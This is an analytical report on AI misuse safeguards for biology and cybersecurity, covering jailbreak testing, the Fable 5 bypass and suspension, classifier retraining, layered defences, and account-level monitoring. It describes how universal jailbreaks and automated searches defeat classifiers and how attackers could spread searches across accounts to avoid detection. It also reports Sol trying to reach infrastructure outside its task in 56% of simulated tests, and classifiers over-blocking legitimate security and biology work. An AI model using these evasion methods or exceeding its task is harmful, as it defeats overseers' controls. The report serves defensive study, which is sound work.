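There is some evidence that novices can use such help. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology task. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% in the AI group. That would be a large effect, though writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

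UK AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success could be because the advice worked, or because persistent people both ask more questions and do better in a laboratory.

OpenAI hypothesizes that attackers would need help at many steps, so it relies on frequent refusals and bans to wear them down. For GPT-5.6, it asked red teamers to attempt six tasks that stand in for work on novel biological threats, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of the red teamers' key prompts. Refusals would do much less to slow someone who already had a universal jailbreak. Banning attackers while they search for one would then matter most, but UK AISI's test did not include such bans.

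The institute's jailbreak tests and its studies of novices are also separate experiments. Neither measures how much a novice would gain from a model that still blocks some questions and only partly answers others.

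## Results in cybersecurity

A model does much the same work to find weaknesses in software whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-5.6: The System Card* argues that a model either can write secure code or can't. If that is right, a developer can't remove the offensive skill and keep the defensive one, so the classifier has to allow or block its use request by request, depending on who is asking. Biology classifiers face the same problem, but the most dangerous biology requests have fewer innocent uses.

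OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 missed more dangerous cases in cybersecurity than in biology, although the test sets were separate and the cybersecurity cases may have been harder. OpenAI reports that in cybersecurity the system caught 74.9% of dangerous prompts, 79.8% of dangerous answers and 80.6% of cases overall. If these figures describe the same cases, checking both prompts and answers caught only 0.8 percentage points more than checking answers alone.

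### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploit development, security assessments of industrial or banking systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
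| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

Security teams regularly and legitimately use some techniques in the top category, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they can do great harm and help attackers far more than defenders.

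The categories are hardest to apply to software flaws. Fixing a simple or already known flaw is benign, finding one that other models could find is low-risk, and finding one that no other widely available model could find is high-risk. A request to make a program safer could belong in any of the three categories, depending on the program's flaws, which the user may not know and the classifier may be unable to identify in advance. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but categorising the answer correctly would require knowing what competing models could have found. The correct category can therefore change when a competitor releases a new model, whereas a list of dangerous pathogens would stay valid.

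Letting the model find ordinary flaws carries some risk, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from its patch. Anthropic allows it, arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. Security researchers and the US government have long taken the same view of responsible disclosure. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation to limit the risk.

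OpenAI's policy on cybersecurity help depends partly on how much the model does by itself. GPT-5.6 may help a person who is leading a search for flaws, but it may not do more autonomous work that could be dangerous if misused, such as running long searches for flaws or chaining attacks on other people's live systems. OpenAI is most concerned about three outcomes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets an attack spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. It expects serious help with cyberattacks to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

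A monitoring system can observe how long a model has worked on a task without human direction more easily than it can establish whether a user has permission to do the work. But the person directing a search for flaws may also be an attacker, so OpenAI's rule leaves some risk of misuse in exchange for blocking defensive work less often.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the model went offline within days because of a disagreement over this line. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the US government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

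Fable's release depended heavily on its safeguards. According to *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Anthropic had described Fable's capabilities as similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model in April and judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Neither Anthropic's account nor press reports mention an automated search for the bypass.

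Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon gave officials its report on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official said that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat.

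At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. The restrictions covered customers outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

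Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because a jailbreak works equally well for an American attacker, but they may have been the fastest legal tool the government had.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. CyberScoop reports that this followed weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 19 days after it went offline.

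### The dispute over Amazon's finding

The administration treated the bypass as a threat to national security. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not surpass Mythos's level. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could make sure its own defences were ready. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

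Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they could not have got elsewhere. In its tests, many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

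Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a good test of whether these answers helped an attacker, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to gain from the result. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that gets ordinary flaws past a classifier might also work for extraordinary ones. Anthropic also says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models. That claim addresses the government's concern more directly, but it needs evidence from attempts to use the same method on harder tasks.

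The exploit demonstration is also hard to place in Anthropic's categories. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it expects to block, yet it called the bypass a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic may not count a demonstration that any current model could write, but its published categories include that exception only for finding flaws, not for developing exploits.

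Anthropic confirms the existence of Amazon's report, what the model produced, and when the controls began and ended. The hour-by-hour account of 12 June comes largely from unnamed people with opposing interests. It is unclear who approached whom. Axios's sources say that Amazon called the officials, while Amazon said in a statement that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

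Claims from bloggers and social media need more caution. Mowshowitz describes the bypass as an ordinary request for help repairing code, which is consistent with what Moussouris said but is not confirmed by Anthropic's account. Pliny the Liberator's separate, disputed claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 rested partly on an alleged copy of the system prompt. Anthropic says that revealing a system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it publishes these prompts itself. On 30 June the company said nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

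### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The claim about detail matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 99% figure, like the 0% that OpenAI reported after its repairs, applies only to a known technique.

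The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to defenders while withholding little from attackers. The classifier's security benefit would then come mainly from stopping related techniques that could have unlocked something worse.

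The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". An outside assessment is stronger evidence than the company's own, but Anthropic reported this one in its own words and without measurements.

### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

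On 26 June, OpenAI previewed its next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to vetted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that it did so at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from defenders. The model became generally available in July.

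UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of Sol, often within hours. Some held up through long tasks aimed at finding flaws or developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive skill. OpenAI reports these results in its system card but does not say whether the institute found the jailbreaks by hand or with a program.

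The findings are more serious than Amazon's, because an attacker whose jailbreak lasts through a long task doesn't have to find a new one for each step.

OpenAI replies that real attackers would not have the testers' privileged access to the monitor's reasoning, the policy wording and the classifiers' labels. That is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary attacker could also find a jailbreak "within hours". But the extra information helps mainly with finding a jailbreak. Once somebody has shared one, other people might be able to use it with ordinary access until OpenAI blocks it.

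The institute had also found a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. The article credits the institute's researchers but does not make clear how much they relied on automated tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The times for the two models do not show much improvement, but the testers may have had different access, and they had more experience with OpenAI's system by the second test.

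Starting on 3 June, four private organisations also spent more than a month testing the safeguards for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then tried promising attacks on longer cyber tasks. The table compares these tests with OpenAI's own search and FAR.AI's leaderboard.

| Tester of GPT-5.6 Sol | Method | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated search | Developer's own access | Best jailbreak solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, then 0% after repairs |
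| Four private organisations | People and automated tools | Classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning | OpenAI says it addressed all findings before launch |
| UK AISI | Not stated | Labels, reasoning and policy wording | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| FAR.AI | Random automated search and an expert's selection | What a paying customer sees | No universal jailbreaks |

UK AISI's success and FAR.AI's failure to find anything are compatible, because the two tests differed in method, access and timing. It is impossible to tell from these tests which difference mattered most.

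There are few published automated results against cyber classifiers. In the table, only the results from OpenAI's search and FAR.AI's random search clearly came from a program. Neither search is equivalent to UK AISI's black-box search against biology classifiers, and there appears to be no published test of that kind for cybersecurity.

That gap is not evidence that cyber classifiers resist automated search, since developers and testers withhold some of their findings.

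### Safeguard tests of the GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release refuses advanced tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an exploit. That rule would cover the kind of demonstration Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5.

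OpenAI tested how often Astra and Sol themselves refused requests in cyber jailbreaks. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for Sol. OpenAI's announcement does not separate attacks that people wrote from those that programs generated.

OpenAI concluded from its internal and external testing that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI's summary gives no success rate for the new automated searches, so outsiders can't compare the results with the 10.0% rate for Sol.

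For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests and its monitoring system uses more context. This addresses a weakness of judging each request alone, because a question that is routine from one account can be alarming from another. A test from an account in good standing may therefore not measure the protection that a suspected attacker would face.

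The safeguards inconvenience some legitimate users. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could interrupt work that does not appear related to cybersecurity. In a comparison covering many subjects, OpenAI reports that Astra gives safer answers than Sol to difficult requests, some of them from human red teamers, and refuses fewer harmless requests. This does not show that defenders in cybersecurity face fewer refusals.

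OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack systems outside their assigned task. On very hard exploit tasks in a simulated environment, without the production cyber safeguards, Sol tried to access surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These tests measure whether a model exceeds its instructions, whereas jailbreak tests measure whether a user can get forbidden help, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

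No safeguard test of GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have been published. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports what both models could do with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. In July the institute had judged Sol capable of attacking at least small company networks with weak defences, provided it already had access to them. The December result does not measure how often a public user could get such help, but it suggests that a successful universal jailbreak would now give an attacker more help than it would have in July.

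OpenAI takes a different approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. Initially, only selected customers in the Daybreak Red programme can use it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the programme gives access to specialised models for authorised security work, and that OpenAI trained an earlier model in it, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. The main safeguard is therefore restricting who may use the model, although OpenAI still monitors its use and blocks some requests.

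OpenAI tested its protections with Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, using Daybreak Red models in a controlled laboratory. The requests progressed from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and taking unauthorised actions on devices. Help Net Security does not report how often the protections stopped these requests, or whether people or a program wrote them. It reports that GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting an out-of-scope service 99.93% of the time in a separate set of tests, but this again measures the model's own conduct, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

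Checking customers' identities establishes who is making a request, which a classifier can't determine from the text. It also makes approved customers' logins a target for attackers, because anyone who steals one gets a model that already refuses less. OpenAI lists protection against stolen credentials among the model's safeguards.

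## Retraining and tightening the classifier

A developer who learns of a successful jailbreak can retrain the classifier to recognise it, lower the threshold so that the classifier blocks more requests, or do both. Retraining has little effect on harmless users if it goes well, but it protects mainly against attacks that resemble the known one. A lower threshold also stops some attacks that nobody has seen yet, but it blocks more harmless requests.

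### The repair loop

Retraining follows a cycle:

1. The developer collects successful attacks from red teamers, bounty hunters, its own automated searches and its monitoring of live traffic.
2. A language model writes many variants of each attack, keeping the technique but changing the dangerous request.
3. The developer trains the classifier on the attacks, the variants and a supply of harmless requests.
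4. The developer tests the new version on attacks left out of training and on harmless traffic, and releases it if it passes.

After retraining, the developer needs to test the classifier on new attacks and on harmless requests. A classifier can do very well on its training attacks by memorising them, and it can stop any attack by blocking more of everything. Retraining can also make it miss older attacks it used to catch, so the developer has to repeat earlier tests too.

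In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well the cycle works when the developer has seen very few attacks. They put an input classifier in front of each of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested six known families of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants for each family, starting from as little as one successful example. Retraining the classifier on these variants cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tested an altered version of each family that the classifier had not trained on, and the success rate of those attacks fell by a factor of more than 15.

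Much of the drop in attack success came from the variants. Across the two test sets combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers repeated the one example, and about 1.3% of the time when they generated 1,000 variants per family. Writing the variants with the strongest available model instead of the weakest lowered attack success by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady from one model to the next.

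Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for a simple filter to match. Compared with retraining, this did nearly as well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones, probably because the patterns depended on particular wording.

Retraining barely raised refusals of harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. A developer would need to test on other traffic, especially the harmless questions most like the attacks.

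### The reported attack and the next one

If an attack worked half the time before the repair, a 240-fold cut leaves a success rate of about 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut leaves 3.3%. If tries are independent, an attacker needs about 330 tries with the original attack for an even chance of at least one success, but only about 20 with an altered version.

The real gap could be wider, because the researchers fixed the altered versions in advance, whereas a search program can keep changing its inputs until one gets past the retrained classifier. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two such programs against two unchanging defences, including the widely used Llama Guard 3. The programs defeated both defences. The paper attributes this to the attacker learning from every failed attempt while the defence learns nothing from the attacks it blocks.

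Several recent projects try to correct the imbalance with defences that learn continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags inputs that differ from its training data as possible new attacks and updates itself on them. It took 2 to 38 updates (median 2) to reach its best defence rate against each new wave of attacks, and its performance on earlier material varied by only 0.4% either way. *Self-Evolving Defense* likewise proposes a system that learns from the attacks it encounters. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) also searches the internet for newly published jailbreaks and extracts attack strategies from research papers, so it can prepare for some attacks before encountering them.

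GuardrailAgent's reported F1 score is 95.8%. F1 combines the share of attacks that a system detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and the second share depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. If half the test prompts were attacks and both shares were 95.8%, the system would wrongly flag about 4.2% of harmless prompts. That is more than 80 times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, so a high F1 score doesn't establish that a system is ready for public use.

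Faster learning shortens how long an attack stays useful, but usually someone must use the attack first. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid repair best suited to misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, which gives the developer time to notice and respond. It is much less suitable when one answer can do serious harm. By that reasoning, rapid repair should work better against a novice who needs help with every stage of a weapons project than against an expert who needs one critical software flaw.

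### Retraining the model as well

A developer can also use successful attacks to retrain the assistant itself. Meng and Zhang (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*. Their system has four parts: a filter for training data, further training of the model, checks on requests and answers, and an automated red team whose successful attacks feed back into the training and the checks.

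The further training used pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. Let m be the log probability that the model assigns to the safe answer minus the log probability that it assigns to the unsafe one, and let m₀ be the same difference for the model before this training. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β · (m − m₀))

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start m equals m₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training increases the difference by 10, the loss falls to 0.31. The method, called direct preference optimization, thus rewards the model for preferring the safe answer more strongly than it did before. It needs no separate model to score the answers.

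On an enlarged set of attacks, the share of harmful requests that got through the whole system fell from 59.7% (95% confidence interval 55.6% to 63.7%) to 3.0% (1.0% to 5.0%). Meng and Zhang had aimed for a rate below 5%, the upper end of the second interval. On a smaller set of 60 prompts, attack success fell only from 30% to 10%, while the share of safe requests that received an acceptable answer rose from 70% to 90%.

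According to the abstract, continuous automated red teaming also found no successful jailbreak under the tested protocol. This is weak evidence of security. The main text doesn't give the number of attempts behind the claim, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the true success rate. The paper's chart of the automated red-team results still shows 3.0% after training, and the zero may refer to a later round. One strength of the test is that the attacking program changed its prompts based on earlier results. But the researchers built both the attacker and the defence, and they used each successful attack to repair the defence. This process can end with no successes because that attacker can't find any new attacks, even though a different attacker might.

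Meng and Zhang call for independent tests on public benchmarks and note that some of their test sets were small. They did not test a large commercial model with a dedicated classifier. Their study is good evidence that preference training can make a poorly protected small model refuse many more attacks, but it provides little evidence of how long a well-protected system would withstand a search for jailbreaks.

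### The price of a wider safety margin

In the same study, Meng and Zhang tested the effect of tightening a filter without improving it. They tried three word lists, each broader than the last, on 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests.

| Word list | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Chosen by people | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| All terms combined | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

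The third list caught four more harmful requests than the second and blocked eleven more harmless ones. These numbers are small, but the developer of a trained classifier faces the same kind of trade-off when setting its threshold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that lowering a classifier's threshold raises its detection rate from 95% to 99% and its false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. Wrongful blocks then rise from 500 to 5,000 per million harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, about ten dangerous exchanges accompany that million, and the lower threshold catches 0.4 more of them on average. That is about 11,000 more wrongful blocks for each additional dangerous exchange caught. If one exchange in 1,000 were dangerous, the figure would be about 110.

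The benefit looks greater when the attacker is a search program. One attempt in 20 gets through at 95% detection, and one in 100 at 99%. A program making independent attempts would therefore need five times as many on average to succeed, which gives the developer five times as many chances to notice it. This is only a rough guide, because a program that learns from its failures would probably need fewer.

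Anthropic chose a very wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5 and launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. The company said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Launching then made sense for people who wanted Fable 5 for other subjects, but biologists got little from the release.

### Who pays

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, although a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called it a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so it could hide a high trigger rate in security work. If security work made up 2% of sessions and every one of them triggered a safeguard, it would add only two percentage points to the average.

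Security staff did complain of much higher rates. The same practitioner said that terms central to routine defensive work, such as the standard identifiers for known software flaws, frequently caused a switch to the weaker model. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response and basic forensic work. Neither man gave a count, and nobody appears to have verified their accounts independently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn said at launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and might reroute some legitimate security work, which is consistent with both accounts.

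Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5's safeguards. This is the company's own figure, and the announcement gives no absolute rate. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which Fable 5 largely could not do, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

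The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Fable's stricter safeguards probably account for most of this five-point gap, though some of it could be chance.

Anthropic rewrote the biology rules that generate the classifier's training data, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it said this had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% across its products. In its September announcement, it described the 85% as a fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measures, and no outsider has confirmed either. Anthropic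 says it checked that the retrained classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no detection rates from before or after the change. Without these rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one.

Professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Fable 5 still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional research and drug development.

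Repairing a classifier can also increase its false positives again. In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as it refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats".

### Weaker answers and vetted users

A developer can reduce the harm from false positives without changing the classifier, for example by passing flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. A student whose question about fermentation triggers the biology classifier then still gets an answer, usually a good one. In the example above, the 4,500 additional requests that were wrongly blocked would get somewhat worse answers instead of refusals.

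Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is safe only as long as that model can't provide the dangerous help itself. By August 2026 Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which it had used at launch. The company says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5. If fallback models keep getting stronger, Anthropic will have to keep checking that they can't provide dangerous help, and may eventually need to put a strict classifier on the fallback too.

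Switching models doesn't always prevent a task from failing, either. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, any task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero.

Users also need to know when they are getting the weaker service. Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models were at first invisible to users, and many AI researchers objected. Anthropic apologised, told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible.

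The text of a request seldom shows who is asking. Under vetted access, a developer checks a person or organisation in advance and then applies looser safeguards to their requests. Dangerous requests should be rarer among verified hospital security teams than among the public, so the developer can set a higher blocking threshold for those teams. Vetting also removes from the general traffic some of the harmless requests that are hardest to classify, so a strict public threshold wrongly blocks fewer requests.

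Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, with delays due to high demand |
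| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None; reviews involve the US government |

Applicants verify their identity and describe their work. Most have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The programme also requires security measures that make stolen logins less useful, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. Approved users may still run into wrongful blocks.

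The lowest tier covers incident response, which Anthropic elsewhere lists as a benign use that its classifiers aren't meant to block. This suggests the classifiers still wrongly blocked such work often enough to need a separate remedy. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can join only this tier, so they can't get help with exploit development, however good their record.

Biology has similar schemes. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to life scientists through a programme developed with the US government. In September, it had enrolled only the first participants. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which says its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A well-known institute is likely to gain access more easily than a small laboratory, and the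 fairness of vetted access depends on how many legitimate users the developer can check.

### When layers fail together

How much a developer gains from combining several layers of defence depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. The chance that a dangerous request gets past layers A and B is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is B's ordinary miss rate. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would then together let through 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate is still 5%.

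Two layers can miss the same attacks even if neither influences the other. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each layer misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses half. Each layer then misses 5.9% of all attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of about 0.35%, but the true rate is about 2.5%, roughly seven times as high, because most attacks that beat one layer are hard and so have an even chance of beating the other. An automated search makes this worse because it keeps moving towards hard attacks. OpenAI's checks on requests and answers for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern, since they seem to miss many of the same biology cases.

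A monitoring layer that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 shows how such a link can arise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the company asks Claude to assess each conversation for harm immediately after answering. Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These company figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out conversations that both systems missed. Because the same model writes the answer and the assessment, an input that misleads it in the first may also mislead it in the second. Business Today also reports that Anthropic warned the system may miss harmful activity when users deliberately try to get around the safeguards.

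Layers are less likely to fail on the same attack when they use different information. A classifier that uses the model's activations, another that examines only the finished text and a check on the customer's identity have different weaknesses, and a stolen login doesn't make it easier to fool a classifier. Retraining every layer on the same attacks can reduce these differences, because the layers may end up with the same gaps. Holding some attacks back from each layer's training would help preserve the differences. To find out whether this had worked, the developer would have to test every layer on the same new attacks and count how many got past all of them.

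## Detecting a search across many requests

A safety classifier that judges one exchange at a time still does so after it is retrained or its threshold is lowered. Its input doesn't include earlier requests, so it gives a request the same score whether it is the user's first or ten-thousandth. It therefore can't link the thousands of attempts, most of them blocked, that make up an automated search. Batch-level monitoring software examines the whole series. It counts the blocks on each account, compares new requests with earlier ones and works out which accounts belong together. The developer can then slow down or ban the accounts that seem to be running a search.

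AISI recommends batch-level monitoring because its automated search is a general method, which developers can't patch the way they would patch a single jailbreak. After a repair, an attacker can run the search again on the repaired classifier. AISI also advises against depending on any single layer that an attacker can optimise against directly. It counts banning accounts after repeated flags as batch-level monitoring, though its own test accounts were exempt from such bans.

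### Counting blocks

Suppose that a classifier blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the rate Anthropic measured for its second-generation system, and that the blocks are independent of each other. A user with 1,000 harmless exchanges then expects λ = 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 blocks. The chance of exactly k blocks is close to

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

which is the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. Subtracting the chances of zero to four blocks from 1 gives the chance of five or more, about 0.017%.

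| Blocks in 1,000 harmless exchanges | Users per million who reach this by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 393,000 |
| 2 or more | 90,000 |
| 3 or more | 14,400 |
| 4 or more | 1,750 |
| 5 or more | 172 |
| 6 or more | 14 |

A search of 660,000 queries, the size of the one that beat Anthropic's classifiers, would produce 66,000 blocks if the classifier blocked one query in ten. A harmless user with as many exchanges would expect 330. The search would reach its fifth block after about 50 queries on average. One block is weak evidence about a user, but under these assumptions a simple count of blocks would expose the search before it had made 0.01% of its queries.

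The assumptions are too generous. Blocks aren't independent, because people ask related questions in a row, and a student writing an essay on pandemics could collect five in an evening. The bigger problem is that the 0.05% is an average over all users. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a biologist, and the classifier blocks 2% of biologists' harmless requests. Biologists with 1,000 exchanges each would average 20 blocks, so nearly all of them would reach five. In a population of a million users, the rule would flag about 1,000 biologists and 172 other harmless users. If ten people were running searches, they would make up less than 1% of the flagged accounts.

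In this example, raising the limit to 50 blocks in 1,000 exchanges would flag almost no biologists but still catch the search after about 500 queries. A higher limit doesn't help security testers, though, because Anthropic deliberately blocks their ordinary work in Claude Fable 5. The classifier could easily block half of a professional tester's requests, a larger share than in the example search, so any limit on the share of blocked requests that catches the search would also flag the tester. Vetted access helps by removing known professionals from the group in which frequent blocks are suspicious.

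OpenAI's stricter safeguards for higher-risk accounts could make this worse. If blocks count towards an account's risk rating, mistaken blocks could lead to stricter safeguards and then more blocks. OpenAI hasn't said whether blocks count. It has warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Bans, rate limits and linked accounts

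An attacker can also spread a search over many accounts so that no account gets many blocks. Bans still help, because accounts take money and effort to get. If the developer banned each account at its fifth block, the 66,000 blocks in the example would use up 13,200 accounts. At an invented price of $10 each, they would cost $132,000, compared with about $330 for the queries themselves. Raising the limit to 50 blocks to protect biologists would cut the cost of the accounts to $13,200. The developer is again trading false positives against security, but here a false positive may cause a harmless user to lose their whole account.

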